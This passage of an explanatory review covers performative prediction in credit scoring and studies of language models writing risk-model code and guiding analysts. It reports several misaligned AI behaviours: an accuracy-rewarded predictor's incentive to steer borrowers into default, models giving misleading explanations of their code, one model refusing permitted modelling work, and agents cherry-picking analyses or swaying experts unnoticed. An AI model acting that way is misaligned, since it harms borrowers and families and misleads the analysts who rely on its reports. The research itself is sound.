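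The effect can also work in borrowers' favour. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) point out in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that a model with lower risk estimates would bring lower interest rates, and some people who used to look risky would then be able to repay. Each borrower therefore has a potential outcome for every interest rate, not only a Y(0) and a Y(1). The records show only the outcome at the rate that followed from the old score.

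### Forecasts that come true after people react

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, showed that a published forecast can still be correct.

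Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast q of a candidate's share of the vote, and R(q) is the share the candidate then gets. Some voters like to back a winner, so a higher forecast brings her more votes. Suppose a forecast of 0% would be too low because she would get 30%, and a forecast of 100% would be too high because she would get 60%. If R has no sudden jumps, some forecast in between must match the result. If R is a straight line, that forecast is about 43%.

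This proves that at least one correct forecast exists, but there may be several, and some may be much better than others for the people concerned. For example, depositors who read a forecast about their bank might make it come true, whether it predicts failure or survival.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended this idea to models that make a separate prediction for each person. They write θ for a model's parameters, such as the weights it gives to income and debt. The distribution that the model induces, D(θ), is the mix of features and outcomes that appears once a lender uses the model. A loss function ℓ measures the error of a prediction, for example as the squared difference between the estimated risk and the outcome. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

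PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is a case from D(θ).

Ordinary training minimizes loss on a fixed set of records. Here, changing θ changes the records as well as the predictions, so a model can be good in two ways. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it induces, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. A performative optimum has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data it would itself induce. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that stability is much easier to check. A lender can collect new data, retrain and see whether the model changes. To confirm an optimum, the lender would have to know how people would respond to every other model.

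Suppose a lender gives a group of similar borrowers the same risk estimate, q, and charges them more interest when q is higher. The extra interest raises their chance of default to 0.2 + 0.5q. Before the lender used risk estimates, everyone paid the basic rate and 20% defaulted, so the first estimate is 20%. The lender then retrains its model after each round of loans.

| Round | Estimate | Borrowers who default |
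|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 35% |
| 3 | 35% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 38.75% |
| Eventually | 40% | 40% |

The estimate settles at 40%, where it is perfectly calibrated. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The constant ε measures how strongly people react. If the parameters of two models differ by one unit, the datasets they induce differ by at most ε, which is the average distance the cases would have to move to turn one dataset into the other. The constant γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and so how precisely a dataset determines the best parameters. The constant β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a case changes, and so how strongly new data can shift the parameters.

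Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the example, ε is 0.5 and, for squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the distance halves each time, from 20 percentage points to 10, 5 and 2.5. For a single estimate like this one, the condition means that raising the estimate by one point must change the default rate by less than one point. Liley and colleagues found the same limit for scores that prompt treatment.

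When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the event always happens if the estimate is below 50% and never happens if it is 50% or more. A lender would face this situation if it gave debt counselling to everyone whose estimated risk of default was 50% or more, the counselling always worked, and everyone else defaulted. Its estimates would then alternate between 0% and 100% forever. The outcome jumps at 50%, so the 1954 argument doesn't apply, and no estimate is correct once the lender acts on it. If the loss doesn't curve at all, γ is zero, and retraining can fail to settle even when people react only slightly. Meeting the condition guarantees that retraining settles, but retraining sometimes settles without it.

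The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, however often a lender has used it before. This is doubtful for loans, because a default stays on a person's credit record and affects the next application. Other researchers have extended the theory to populations in which effects carry over from one round to the next.

### Learning and steering

At the stable estimate of 40%, the squared error is 0.36 for the 40% of borrowers who default and 0.16 for the 60% who repay, which averages 0.24. If the lender instead gave everyone an estimate of 0% and charged them accordingly, only 20% would default. The error would be 1 for them and 0 for everyone else, or 0.20 on average. The 0% estimate is wrong, but it has a lower error than the calibrated one because fewer borrowers default, which makes outcomes easier to predict. In this example, the average error for an estimate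 of q is 0.2 + 0.1q, so it is lowest at 0%, the performative optimum.

Retraining would never find it. On records in which 40% of borrowers default, an estimate of 0% has an error of 0.40, far worse than 0.24. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of a new model into two parts:

error of the new model = its error on current data + the change in its error once people react.

For an estimate of 0%, the sum is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20. They call reducing the first part "learning", or finding patterns in the data as they are, and reducing the second part "steering", or moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data such a model generates never give its users a reason to doubt it.

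Steering helps borrowers in this example, but it doesn't always. If borrowers react more strongly, so that the chance of default is 0.2 + 0.75q, the most accurate estimate is at the other end of the scale.

| Estimate | Default rate, weaker reaction | Error | Default rate, stronger reaction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 40% | 40% (stable) | 0.24 | 50% | 0.26 |
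| 80% | 60% | 0.28 | 80% (stable) | 0.16 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.30 | 95% | 0.05 |

With the stronger reaction, a lender that cared only about accuracy would predict that everyone will default, and charge them so much that 95% of them would. An AI predictor rewarded for accuracy would have the same incentive. The definition of performative risk does not count those defaults as harm.

Steering can also widen the gap between groups. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and their formulas apply equally well to loans. In a lending example, two groups of equal size would default at rates of 60% and 40% if the lender gave everyone an estimate of 50%. Each point of difference between a group's estimate and 50% moves its default rate by 0.2 points in the same direction. The stable estimates are 62.5% and 37.5%, and both match the default rates they produce. The estimates with the lowest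 squared error are about 66.7% and 33.3%, although they produce default rates of about 63.3% and 36.7%. The lender reduces its error by exaggerating the difference between the groups, because this makes the real difference larger and the outcomes easier to predict.

The best estimate also depends on how the lender measures error. Many credit models use logarithmic loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions very heavily and so rules out an estimate of 0%. In the first example, with the weaker reaction, the best estimate under this loss is about 18%, at which 29% of borrowers default. The stable estimate is 40% under either measure.

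Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable models and optima lie close together when people react weakly. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change when a case changes by one unit. In the first example, the actual distance is 40 percentage points and the limit is 50, so the guarantee is almost useless for a reaction of that size.

### A simulated credit market

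Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation that started from the records of 18,357 people in a public credit dataset, about 45% of whom had defaulted. A simulated bank fitted a logistic regression to ten features. Applicants could alter three of them: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many property loans they had. They wanted to appear as safe as possible, but larger changes cost them more. Under the assumed costs, each applicant changed a feature in proportion to its weight in the bank's model, so that

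new feature = old feature − ε · weight.

A larger ε makes changes easier for applicants, so they make bigger ones. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small, but the model kept changing when ε was large. Of the values tested, only ε = 0.01 met the mathematical condition that guarantees settling, so in practice retraining may settle more often than the theory guarantees.

The starting records are real, but the applicants' reactions come entirely from the formula. The simulation also holds repayment fixed, so applicants change how they look to the bank but not whether they default, and the results provide no evidence about the effect of interest rates. Kehrenberg and colleagues treat the effect of interest and changes in applicants' features as separate problems. They suggest a bank might deal with the first by predicting default at a given rate, but consider the second harder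 because it breaks the patterns the model learned.

The convergence proof also excludes most neural networks, because their loss does not curve upwards around a single best set of parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this limit by measuring how strongly people react to changes in the model's predictions, rather than in its parameters. It uses a similar credit simulation and suggests that a retrained model becomes more robust by relying less on the features that applicants can change.

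### What old scores can reveal about new ones

A lender that kept its old scores might hope to use them to predict what would happen under a new model. It would need to estimate

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the expected outcome for people with features x if the lender gave them a score of ŷ, whatever score the old model gave them. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues study when this is possible, assuming that the score affects a person's outcome but not their features.

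Lenders generally can't use their records to separate the effect of a borrower's features from the effect of the interest rate, because a model normally gives the same score to everyone with the same features. If the score depends only on income, all applicants who earn $30,000 get the same score and the same rate, so a lender can't tell whether those who defaulted did so because of the low income or the high rate. This is another failure of overlap. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the records are more informative.

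In the simplest case, the scores are partly random, for instance because the lender added noise to protect applicants' privacy. Similar people then paid different rates, and an analyst can compare them.

A score can also be more complicated than the real relationship between features and default. Suppose that, at a fixed interest rate, the default rate falls in a straight line as income rises, but the lender's score follows a curve. If defaults in the records follow a similar curve, the score must have caused it. The analyst can conclude this only by knowing that the relationship at a fixed rate is a straight line.

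Finally, a lender may sort applicants into a few score bands and charge everyone in a band the same interest rate. An analyst can then compare applicants just above and just below a boundary, as with patients on either side of a treatment threshold. To apply the result to other borrowers, the analyst must assume that a given change in score has the same effect on everyone.

They tested all three on 200,000 census records with invented effects of the predictions. When the old predictions were an exact linear function of the features, adding them to the new model as an input made it less accurate than leaving them out. In each of the three favourable situations, adding them made the model about as accurate as one trained on data collected under the new predictions, and even a small amount of noise was enough to produce this result.

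These tests also don't account for who accepts the loan. Applicants offered a high rate can turn it down, and those with better offers elsewhere are the most likely to do so, so the people who accept may be worse risks than those who decline. If so, a jump in defaults at a band's edge reflects both the higher rate and a change in who borrows. Assigning rates at random would not separate the two unless the lender also found out what happened to the people who declined.

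Mendler-Dünner and colleagues write that regulation prevents lenders from setting interest rates at random to study their effects, though the rules surely differ between countries. They also found that public datasets rarely include the predictions people received, though keeping them would cost a lender very little.

### Testing whether a score has any effect

Before estimating the effect of a score, a lender might want to know whether there is one. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose to assign predictions at random to two groups and compare their outcomes with a standard statistical test. If d is the difference between the two groups' default rates and s is their sum, the number of people they calculate for each group is

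N = 3.84 · (2s − s²) / (2d²),

where 3.84 is the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level.

In the first lending example, estimates of 30% and 50% lead to default rates of 35% and 45%, and the formula gives about 185 borrowers per group. For default rates of 10% and 11%, it gives about 7,200 per group. At these sizes, the average result only just reaches significance, so a test would miss the effect about half the time. To detect it four times out of five, a lender would need roughly twice as many people.

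A one-percentage-point effect is hard to detect, but it means 10,000 extra defaults among a million borrowers. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that if a possible effect is too subtle to test at an acceptable cost, and no other method is available, it may be wrong to deploy a model at all. If the score does affect defaults, a random test also harms some borrowers, who pay more for no reason and default as a result. With five-year loans, the lender would wait years for the full results.

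The test compares only overall default rates, so it can miss effects that cancel out. A high interest rate might push some borrowers into default and lead others to cut their spending and repay early.

Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no dataset built to study this kind of effect, so they tried the test on records from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended clothes in random positions. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. The test detected an effect of position on men's clicks but not on women's. The effect on men was so small that, even with samples of 100,000, the test detected it only about half the time. This shows that the test can work on real records, but placing clothes on a web page is very different from making a prediction about a person, and even more different from making a loan.

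### From a pilot to the whole market

A lender may try a new score in one region before using it nationally. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how much a model's error can increase in such a move when people in both places react to its predictions. In the worst case, people in the pilot behave as the model predicts, and everyone else does the opposite. If high rates caused defaults in the pilot region, the score would look excellent there. But borrowers rated high-risk in the rest of the country might refinance or get help from relatives, and the score would be badly wrong.

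The researchers prove limits on the error that depend on the share of people in the pilot whose data change in response to the predictions. A larger pilot reduces sampling error, but if the same share of people react, it doesn't remove the error their reactions cause. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between changing people and learning from them.

They illustrate the result with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them (3%). They treat these changes as reactions to a model that assigns job training. With 95% confidence, the model's loss in the whole population would exceed its loss in the sample by at most 0.3, of which 0.29 comes from the 3% who changed and 0.01 from sampling. This limit is very loose, since a model that gave everyone a 50% risk would have a total loss of only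 0.69 on the same logarithmic scale. The actual increase could be much smaller. A real application would also need records of past predictions, which agencies have rarely kept.

In this theory, the first model, fitted before anybody has reacted to it, has the best guarantee for new people. Retraining on the pilot weakens the guarantee for each later model, but the pilot data are still useful for estimating how many people will react.

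### When refused applicants are missing

Retraining becomes less reliable if the lender sees repayment only from the applicants it accepts. This is the selective labels problem, which also arises in bail decisions. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that a lender that retrains only on accepted applicants can end up as far from the stable model as its range of possible models allows, even when there is no performative effect.

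In that example, every applicant would repay, but 10% belong to group A and 90% to group B. The model has a single weight, which can only raise the estimated chance of repayment for group A and lower it equally for group B. If the model is trained on everyone's outcomes, the best weight is zero, and the lender accepts all applicants. If the lender starts with any weight above zero, it accepts only group A. They all repay, so retraining increases the weight to its maximum, and the lender keeps refusing 90% of applicants and never learns that they would have repaid.

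Valdrighi and colleagues use the features of refused applicants, which the lender does know, to set a lower and an upper limit on each applicant's chance of repayment. They then train the model to do well even if the least favourable values within those limits are true. The limits come from similar people whom the lender accepted. Suppose 70% of accepted applicants with a credit score of 600 repay, and the lender assumes that 50 points of credit score change the chance of repayment by at most 10 percentage points. Refused applicants with a score of 550 must then have a repayment chance between 60% and 80%.

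They tested the method in a simulated credit market with 100,000 applicants per round, using data from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. After each round, credit scores rose or fell depending on the model's estimates and on how likely people were to repay. After 400 rounds, the average limits for refused applicants were 16% and 24%. The method came closer than competing methods to the stable model that a lender would reach if it knew everyone's outcomes. A doubly robust estimator, similar to the one for child-welfare calls, did far worse, perhaps because a strict cut-off for loans leaves no overlap between accepted and refused applicants.

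The weak point is the assumption about how quickly repayment changes with credit score. A lender can't confirm it from accepted applicants alone, because people just below the cut-off might be very different. The simulation used the correct value, but errors of up to 50% in either direction made no visible difference to the model's loss. Valdrighi and colleagues also estimated the value from a small group of applicants accepted at random. A real lender could do the same, but would make some bad loans.

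As in the earlier credit simulation, a person's chance of repaying depends only on their features, so a higher interest rate doesn't make them more likely to default. A lender that raised rates for risky applicants and refused the riskiest would face both problems.

### Is a stable score good for borrowers?

None of these works measures how much predictions change the default rate on real loans, which is the number that matters most. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues list lending among the areas where researchers have documented effects of predictions, but they don't give a figure. Most of the field evidence in this literature comes from other areas. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a randomised experiment on web searches, in which consistently moving the top result down the page reduced its traffic by as much as 66%. The study of Wisconsin's dropout warnings found weak effects or none. Results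 this different are little help in estimating how many borrowers default because of a high risk score.

The answer probably also depends on competition. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define a firm's performative power as the most it can change people's behaviour or outcomes, on average, by changing its algorithm. In a simple model, two firms with identical services have no such power, because customers can switch. Similarly, a borrower overcharged by one bank could go to another, but that would protect borrowers much less if all the banks bought their scores from the same company.

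De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, object to the theory's aims. They argue that the field treats the effects of predictions as a technical problem and looks for an equilibrium, when it should judge a model by what happens after people start using it. Writing mainly about governments, they say that an organisation should compare a model with its current practice, and that deciding which effects are desirable is a political choice. By their standard, the stable score in the first lending example looks bad because it doubled the default rate from 20% to 40%, even though it is perfectly calibrated.

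The criticism is justified for the results about retraining, which concern only whether the model settles and how accurate it is. It is less justified for the framework as a whole, since a loss function could include harm to borrowers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss a 2018 study by Liu and co-authors that accounts for such harm. A default costs the lender money, and it also makes the borrower poorer and damages their credit record. The study found that requiring a lender to meet common fairness criteria may therefore fail to help a disadvantaged group in the long run.

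Lower estimates would lose the lender money, however. Suppose the lender loses the whole loan when a borrower defaults, and sets the interest so that it would break even if its estimate were right. At the stable estimate of 40%, it charges 67% interest, and the interest from the 60% of borrowers who repay covers its losses exactly. At an estimate of 0%, it charges no interest and loses $20 of every $100 it lends. At 60%, it charges 150%, half the borrowers default, and it makes $25 per $100 lent. A lender without competitors therefore gains by overestimating risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite Martin's work on "predatory predictions", which finds that economic incentives can favour this kind of false alarm.

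So a lender that minimised its squared error would soon go bankrupt, and one that maximised its profit would cause more defaults than the stable score does. To keep defaults near 20%, somebody else would have to cover the lender's losses, as a government could with a subsidy. A government could also cap interest rates, but lenders might then refuse applicants they could no longer charge enough.

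## Language models that write risk models

A bank or welfare agency can now ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write the code for a risk model. If the request doesn't specify which records to train on, the language model has to choose. In child welfare, that choice determines whether the scores estimate the risk if the agency doesn't investigate or the risk under its past policy. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), Zhang and Coston tested how eleven language models from OpenAI and Anthropic make this choice. Coston also led the Allegheny comparison.

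### One task and seven prompts

Each request contained a description of a dataset, definitions of its columns, ten sample rows and an instruction to write Python code for a predictive model. In every dataset, a past decision could have changed the recorded outcome. The intended target was E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without the intervention, given the features X.

| Setting | Intervention | Outcome | Share who received the intervention |
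|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | Investigation, with services | Another report within six months | 51% |
| Health care | Care-management programme | Cost of care | 0.9% |
| Employment | Job training | Later earnings | 9.9% |

The child-welfare records are synthetic. Zhang and Coston set the average risk of another report at 30% without an investigation and 10% with one. Their estimates for Allegheny County are 30% and 20%. The health records are also synthetic and come from a 2019 study of a widely used algorithm that predicted spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The employment records combine an American job-training experiment with a comparison group from outside it.

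The shortest child welfare prompt was a request for a model of the re-referral column to identify high-risk children and "inform future screening decisions". It left unclear whether "high risk" meant with or without an investigation, although the column definitions showed that investigated families were referred for counselling, home visits and other services over the next six months.

Three longer prompts added a plain description of the setting, including that investigations might protect children, and that the language model could use the screening decision in training but not as an input to the finished risk model, because workers would see the score before deciding. One left the target implicit, one specified it as cases at high risk "under screen out", and one defined that phrase in full. A more technical prompt gave the target in potential-outcomes notation and included an instruction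 to assume ignorability. Another included an instruction to train only on screened-out cases, with the reason for it. The fullest prompt contained the notation, the assumption and the training instruction.

Zhang and Coston tested six language models in August 2026 and five newer ones in late September. They sent each prompt to each language model 30 times for each of four datasets, which produced 9,240 responses. The fourth dataset was a second set of child-welfare records with a more complicated pattern of risk.

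### Scoring the code and the explanation

They accepted code that trained only on untreated people, used inverse weighting as in the Allegheny work, or trained on everyone with the intervention as an input and then set that input to zero when making predictions. They rejected code that reweighted treated and untreated people and trained on them together, because outcomes under treatment would still affect the predictions.

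Claude Opus 4.8, also one of the language models tested, scored every response against a written rubric. It checked whether the code used an accepted procedure and whether the explanation matched the code. It also recorded whether the explanation acknowledged decision dependency, named any assumptions and claimed to estimate the intended target.

One author checked these labels by scoring samples by hand. The author and Opus agreed on whether the code used an accepted procedure in all 250 of the earlier responses they compared and in 170 of 171 newer ones, so the results for code are reliable. The labels for explanations are less reliable. In a sample of 105 newer responses, Opus rated every explanation as accurate, but the author found three inaccurate.

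### Results with and without guidance

The table shows the percentage of responses whose code used an accepted procedure, with child welfare represented by the first of its two datasets.

| Added to the prompt | Earlier: child welfare | Earlier: health | Earlier: jobs | Newer: child welfare | Newer: health | Newer: jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 20 | 23 | 2 | 78 |
| Plain description | 51 | 57 | 51 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
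| Description and brief target | 56 | 67 | 79 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Description and full target | 68 | 72 | 78 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Notation and assumption | 93 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Training instruction | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Notation, assumption and instruction | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Language models differed widely around these averages. Without guidance, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 24 of the newer set's 34 correct child-welfare responses, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote none. In employment, GPT-6 Astra wrote 3 correct responses out of 30, while each of the other four newer models wrote at least 26. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 29 of the earlier set's 36 correct employment responses.

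With a plain description, the earlier set's 51% in child welfare also averages two extremes. GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 used an accepted procedure in 89 of 90 responses, while GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 2 of 90. The gap between the two sets therefore partly reflects which language models Zhang and Coston included in each. Comparing successive versions of the same product is fairer and still shows progress. With the plain description, Sonnet went from 2 correct child-welfare responses out of 30 to all 30. Without guidance, Opus went from 0 to 24, but Sonnet stayed at 0.

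GPT-5.6 Sol also declined 43 times to build a model for individual children, citing concerns about ranking families, and offered aggregate analyses instead. The percentages exclude these refusals and one by GPT-5. None of the newer language models refused.

Zhang and Coston conclude that describing the practical setting seems to be enough for the newer language models. However, their description also gave a strong hint towards the accepted procedures. Besides explaining how investigations might affect outcomes, it said that the screening decision could be used in training but not as an input later. All three plain-language prompts included this hint, so the experiment can't show how well the newer language models would have done without it.

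### Naming the problem without fixing it

Without guidance, 80% of the newer set's child-welfare responses acknowledged decision dependency, but only 23% dealt with it in the code. In total, 57% (86 of 150) acknowledged the problem without dealing with it, as did 40% of health responses and 14% of employment responses.

Many of these responses included a warning that their scores had this problem. One explained that an employment model predicted earnings under the historical mix of people who enrolled in training and people who did not, rather than earnings without training. Opus found such warnings in 63 of the 86 child-welfare responses, 25 of the 60 health responses and all 21 employment responses. The other 23 child-welfare responses discussed the problem without clearly stating that it affected their scores, so a reader could easily assume that the code had dealt with it.

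Zhang and Coston call a response misleading if it contains an unqualified claim to estimate the intended target, but the code doesn't estimate that target or the explanation misdescribes the code. In one example, the code trained a model on both investigated and uninvestigated families, but the explanation described the output as a ranking by risk "if a case were not screened in".

Among the earlier language models, such claims were more common with the plain-language prompts (8.1% of responses) than without guidance (3.8%). Those prompts describe what the agency wants, so a weaker language model may repeat the description as if it applied to the code. Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano produced 129 of the 131 misleading responses to these prompts. Among the newer models, the rates were 0.15% with the plain-language prompts and 1.1% without guidance. The true rates may be somewhat higher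 because Opus missed some inaccurate explanations.

Asking a language model whether its code deals with the problem is useful, but the answers are far from dependable. In a follow-up on the first child-welfare dataset, Zhang and Coston asked the earlier language models which children's outcomes they had used, and how confident they were that this choice avoided distortion from past services. The language models could also answer that their approach did not try to avoid it. When the question asked for a percentage, they gave that answer for 75% of the responses with the wrong procedure and 13% of those with a right one. In 331 of 1,260 cases, the same language model gave that answer when asked for a percentage but chose a confidence level when asked to pick from a list. The question also revealed what the problem was, so an analyst would need to know about decision dependency to ask it.

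Correct code still relies on the assumptions of ignorability and overlap, which an analyst can assess only if someone mentions them. When the prompt simply said to train on untreated cases, 2.4% of the earlier set's correct responses named at least one assumption, compared with 21% of the newer set's. A response counted even if it didn't consider whether the assumption was plausible.

More explicit instructions sometimes led to poorer documentation. In child welfare, the newer language models named an assumption in 36% of responses to the training instruction. With only the plain description, they had to work out the procedure themselves, and they named an assumption in 96% of the responses eligible for this measure (133 of 139). An analyst who specifies the procedure gets the right code but may have to supply the assumptions.

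### Was the unguided request fair?

The task in the unguided prompt is to model a recorded column, and a model trained on all the records literally does that. An agency planning next year's staffing would want such a model. The mention of screening decisions suggests that the agency wants to predict the risk without an investigation, but a careful consultant might ask which it meant. The language models could not ask, because each exchange ended after one prompt and one response.

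It seems reasonable to give credit to responses that predicted recorded outcomes and plainly said so. By this more generous standard, 65% of the newer set's unguided responses were acceptable in child welfare, 92% in employment, and only 19% in health care. The language models look considerably better, but about a third of the child-welfare responses still gave a screening agency the wrong scores without a clear warning.

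Health care has the lowest rate, but the mistake probably matters least there because only 0.9% of patients were in the programme. Even if the programme halved their costs, average recorded costs would be only about half a percent lower than without it, although the gap could be much larger among the sickest patients if many of them were enrolled. In child welfare, workers investigated about half of the cases. If they had chosen cases regardless of risk, the average recorded risk would be about 20%, compared with 30% if no cases had been investigated.

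The language models may have scored highly in employment because they were already familiar with the data. Economists have used these records to study causal methods since Robert LaLonde published an analysis of them in 1986, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models had seen this literature in training. Zhang and Coston had renamed the columns and altered the numbers to make the data harder to recognise. A search of the newer set's responses found names connected with the original sources in only 17 of 1,050 employment responses, compared with 276 of 1,050 health responses.

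The language models did worst on the health dataset, whose source they named most often. This looks like evidence against the familiarity explanation, but the dataset is famous for a different flaw, using cost as a stand-in for need. A language model that recognised it might warn about cost and overlook the programme's effect. If familiarity does explain the 78% in employment, an agency with its own unpublished records should expect something closer to the child-welfare result. The second set of child-welfare records gave a similar figure, 27%.

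Zhang and Coston did not run any of the code, so they don't know how often it would have worked or how accurate the predictions would have been. They also had no human comparison group. Experienced developers have made the same mistake in medicine and child welfare, and some analysts given the unguided prompt would surely make it too. The experiment therefore shows that language models are unreliable at this task, but it does not show whether they are worse at it than the people they might replace.

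### Analysts who follow the agent

An analyst who reviews the code could catch the error, but *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, gives a reason to doubt that analysts will do so reliably. The paper reports a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, who are unusually well prepared to notice problems like decision dependency. Each used an AI coding agent, a language model that can write and run code, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative, and then had to recommend whether to expand or end a programme that gave farmers advice.

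In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), participants faced four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. They chose whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, whether to assess all members' farms or only those in the programme, which of two comparison methods to use, and which of two ways to weight the farms. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent made an honest case for that option, and participants didn't know that anyone had assigned it a preference.

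Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They did so 92% of the time when choosing the outcome measure, the decision closest to the one in Zhang and Coston's experiment. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives in 39% of decisions. Even those who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

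The agent's assigned preference on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. But in an exploratory analysis, its preferences on the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. When participants later justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made but only 15% mentioned the agent, so a supervisor reading their reasons would have had little idea where they came from.

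Both options in the trial were defensible, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, and the trial doesn't show that experts will accept a wrong procedure. Participants might have objected to an option they knew to be unsuitable. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, notes that the task was fairly low-stakes and value-neutral, and suggests that people are harder to sway when the task matters more to them. The agent may even have improved the work overall. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, 6% of analyses had serious flaws with the agent, compared with 55% without it.

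Yet decision dependency may be harder to catch than anything in the trial. The agent in the trial argued openly for its option, so participants at least knew there was a choice. An agent may write code that trains on every record without arguing for that approach, and the resulting model will do well on held-out data. The participants' agent ran on Opus 4.8, which did not use an accepted procedure in any of its 30 unguided responses on the first child-welfare dataset.

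Users may be more likely to overlook the choice of training data when an agent writes the code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Data analysis and writing grew from about 10% of sessions in October 2025 to 20% in April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Restricting the training data to uninvestigated families takes one line of code and can look like a technical detail, so users may leave it to the agent even though it changes what the scores mean.

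If many agencies rely on the same agent, they may make the same mistake. KIberblick reports that when the agent had no assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Using several language models would produce more varied analyses. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) covers about 5,000 automated analyses of three datasets. Zhang and Coston cite its finding that conclusions varied with the language model and its assigned persona, even when every analysis had to estimate the same quantity. An agency that sent the unguided child-welfare prompt to both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra would often get two different procedures, which could alert it that there was a choice to make. But variety also makes it easier to pick a convenient answer. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing assigned beliefs often reached opposite conclusions from the same data,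 partly because they tried several analyses and selected one that fitted the belief.

### Writing the request and checking the code

Zhang and Coston recommend stating the target in both words and notation, identifying the past decision and explaining how it affects the outcome. The request should also specify the training records and the assumptions that justify using them. But an analyst who can write all this has already solved the problem, and those who most need help are likely to send something closer to the unguided prompt. The plain description is more realistic for them, because a caseworker with no statistical training could explain that services change what happens to a family, provided someone realises that this is worth mentioning.

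They also recommend checking the code itself rather than relying on the explanation. The reviewer should find out which column the code predicts, which records it trains on, how it weights them and how it handles the past decision when making a prediction. These checks would have exposed the misleading child-welfare response, whose code also trained on investigated families. They would not reveal whether caseworkers had acted on something missing from the data, or whether health costs are a fair measure of need. Zhang and Coston have not yet tested whether analysts who follow this advice make fewer mistakes.

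## Language models that advise on interventions

A manager may skip the risk model and ask a language model what would happen if the organisation did something new. A court administrator might ask whether phoning defendants before their hearings would bring more of them to court. The language model's answer is based on its training text, most of which describes what happened under the decisions people actually took.

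### Why passive training might not be enough

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in a large collection of existing text. This training is passive because the model doesn't take actions and observe their results. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal et al., 2026) restates an old objection that passive training captures P(Y | X), or how often Y occurs when X does. Advice requires P(Y | do(X)), or how often Y would occur if somebody made X happen.

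In Jefferson County, Colorado, for example, 92% of the defendants a caller reached by phone attended court, compared with 73% of the others. The calls may have caused the whole gap, in which case phoning until everybody answered would raise attendance to 92%, or none of it, in which case attendance would not change. Both cases produce the same records, so reading a million more of them would not show which is true.

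Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced the "do" notation, argues that a system fitted only to observed data can't, even in principle, get beyond associations, whatever it is trained to optimise. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes him on this point.

Alaswad and colleagues prefer world models, which take an action as an explicit input and predict the state that follows. But they concede that a world model trained only on passive observations can also learn spurious correlations, so the objection is more to the data than to the type of model.

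### Text that reports experiments

Lampinen and colleagues reply that passive data can include records of interventions. Scientific articles and programmers' accounts of fixing bugs describe what someone changed and what happened next. Trial results are still experimental evidence when someone only reads about them. A language model trained on reports of the New York trial, in which text messages cut missed court dates by 8 percentage points, therefore has information about the messages' effect. It still has to distinguish such reports from the many texts that present a correlation as an effect.

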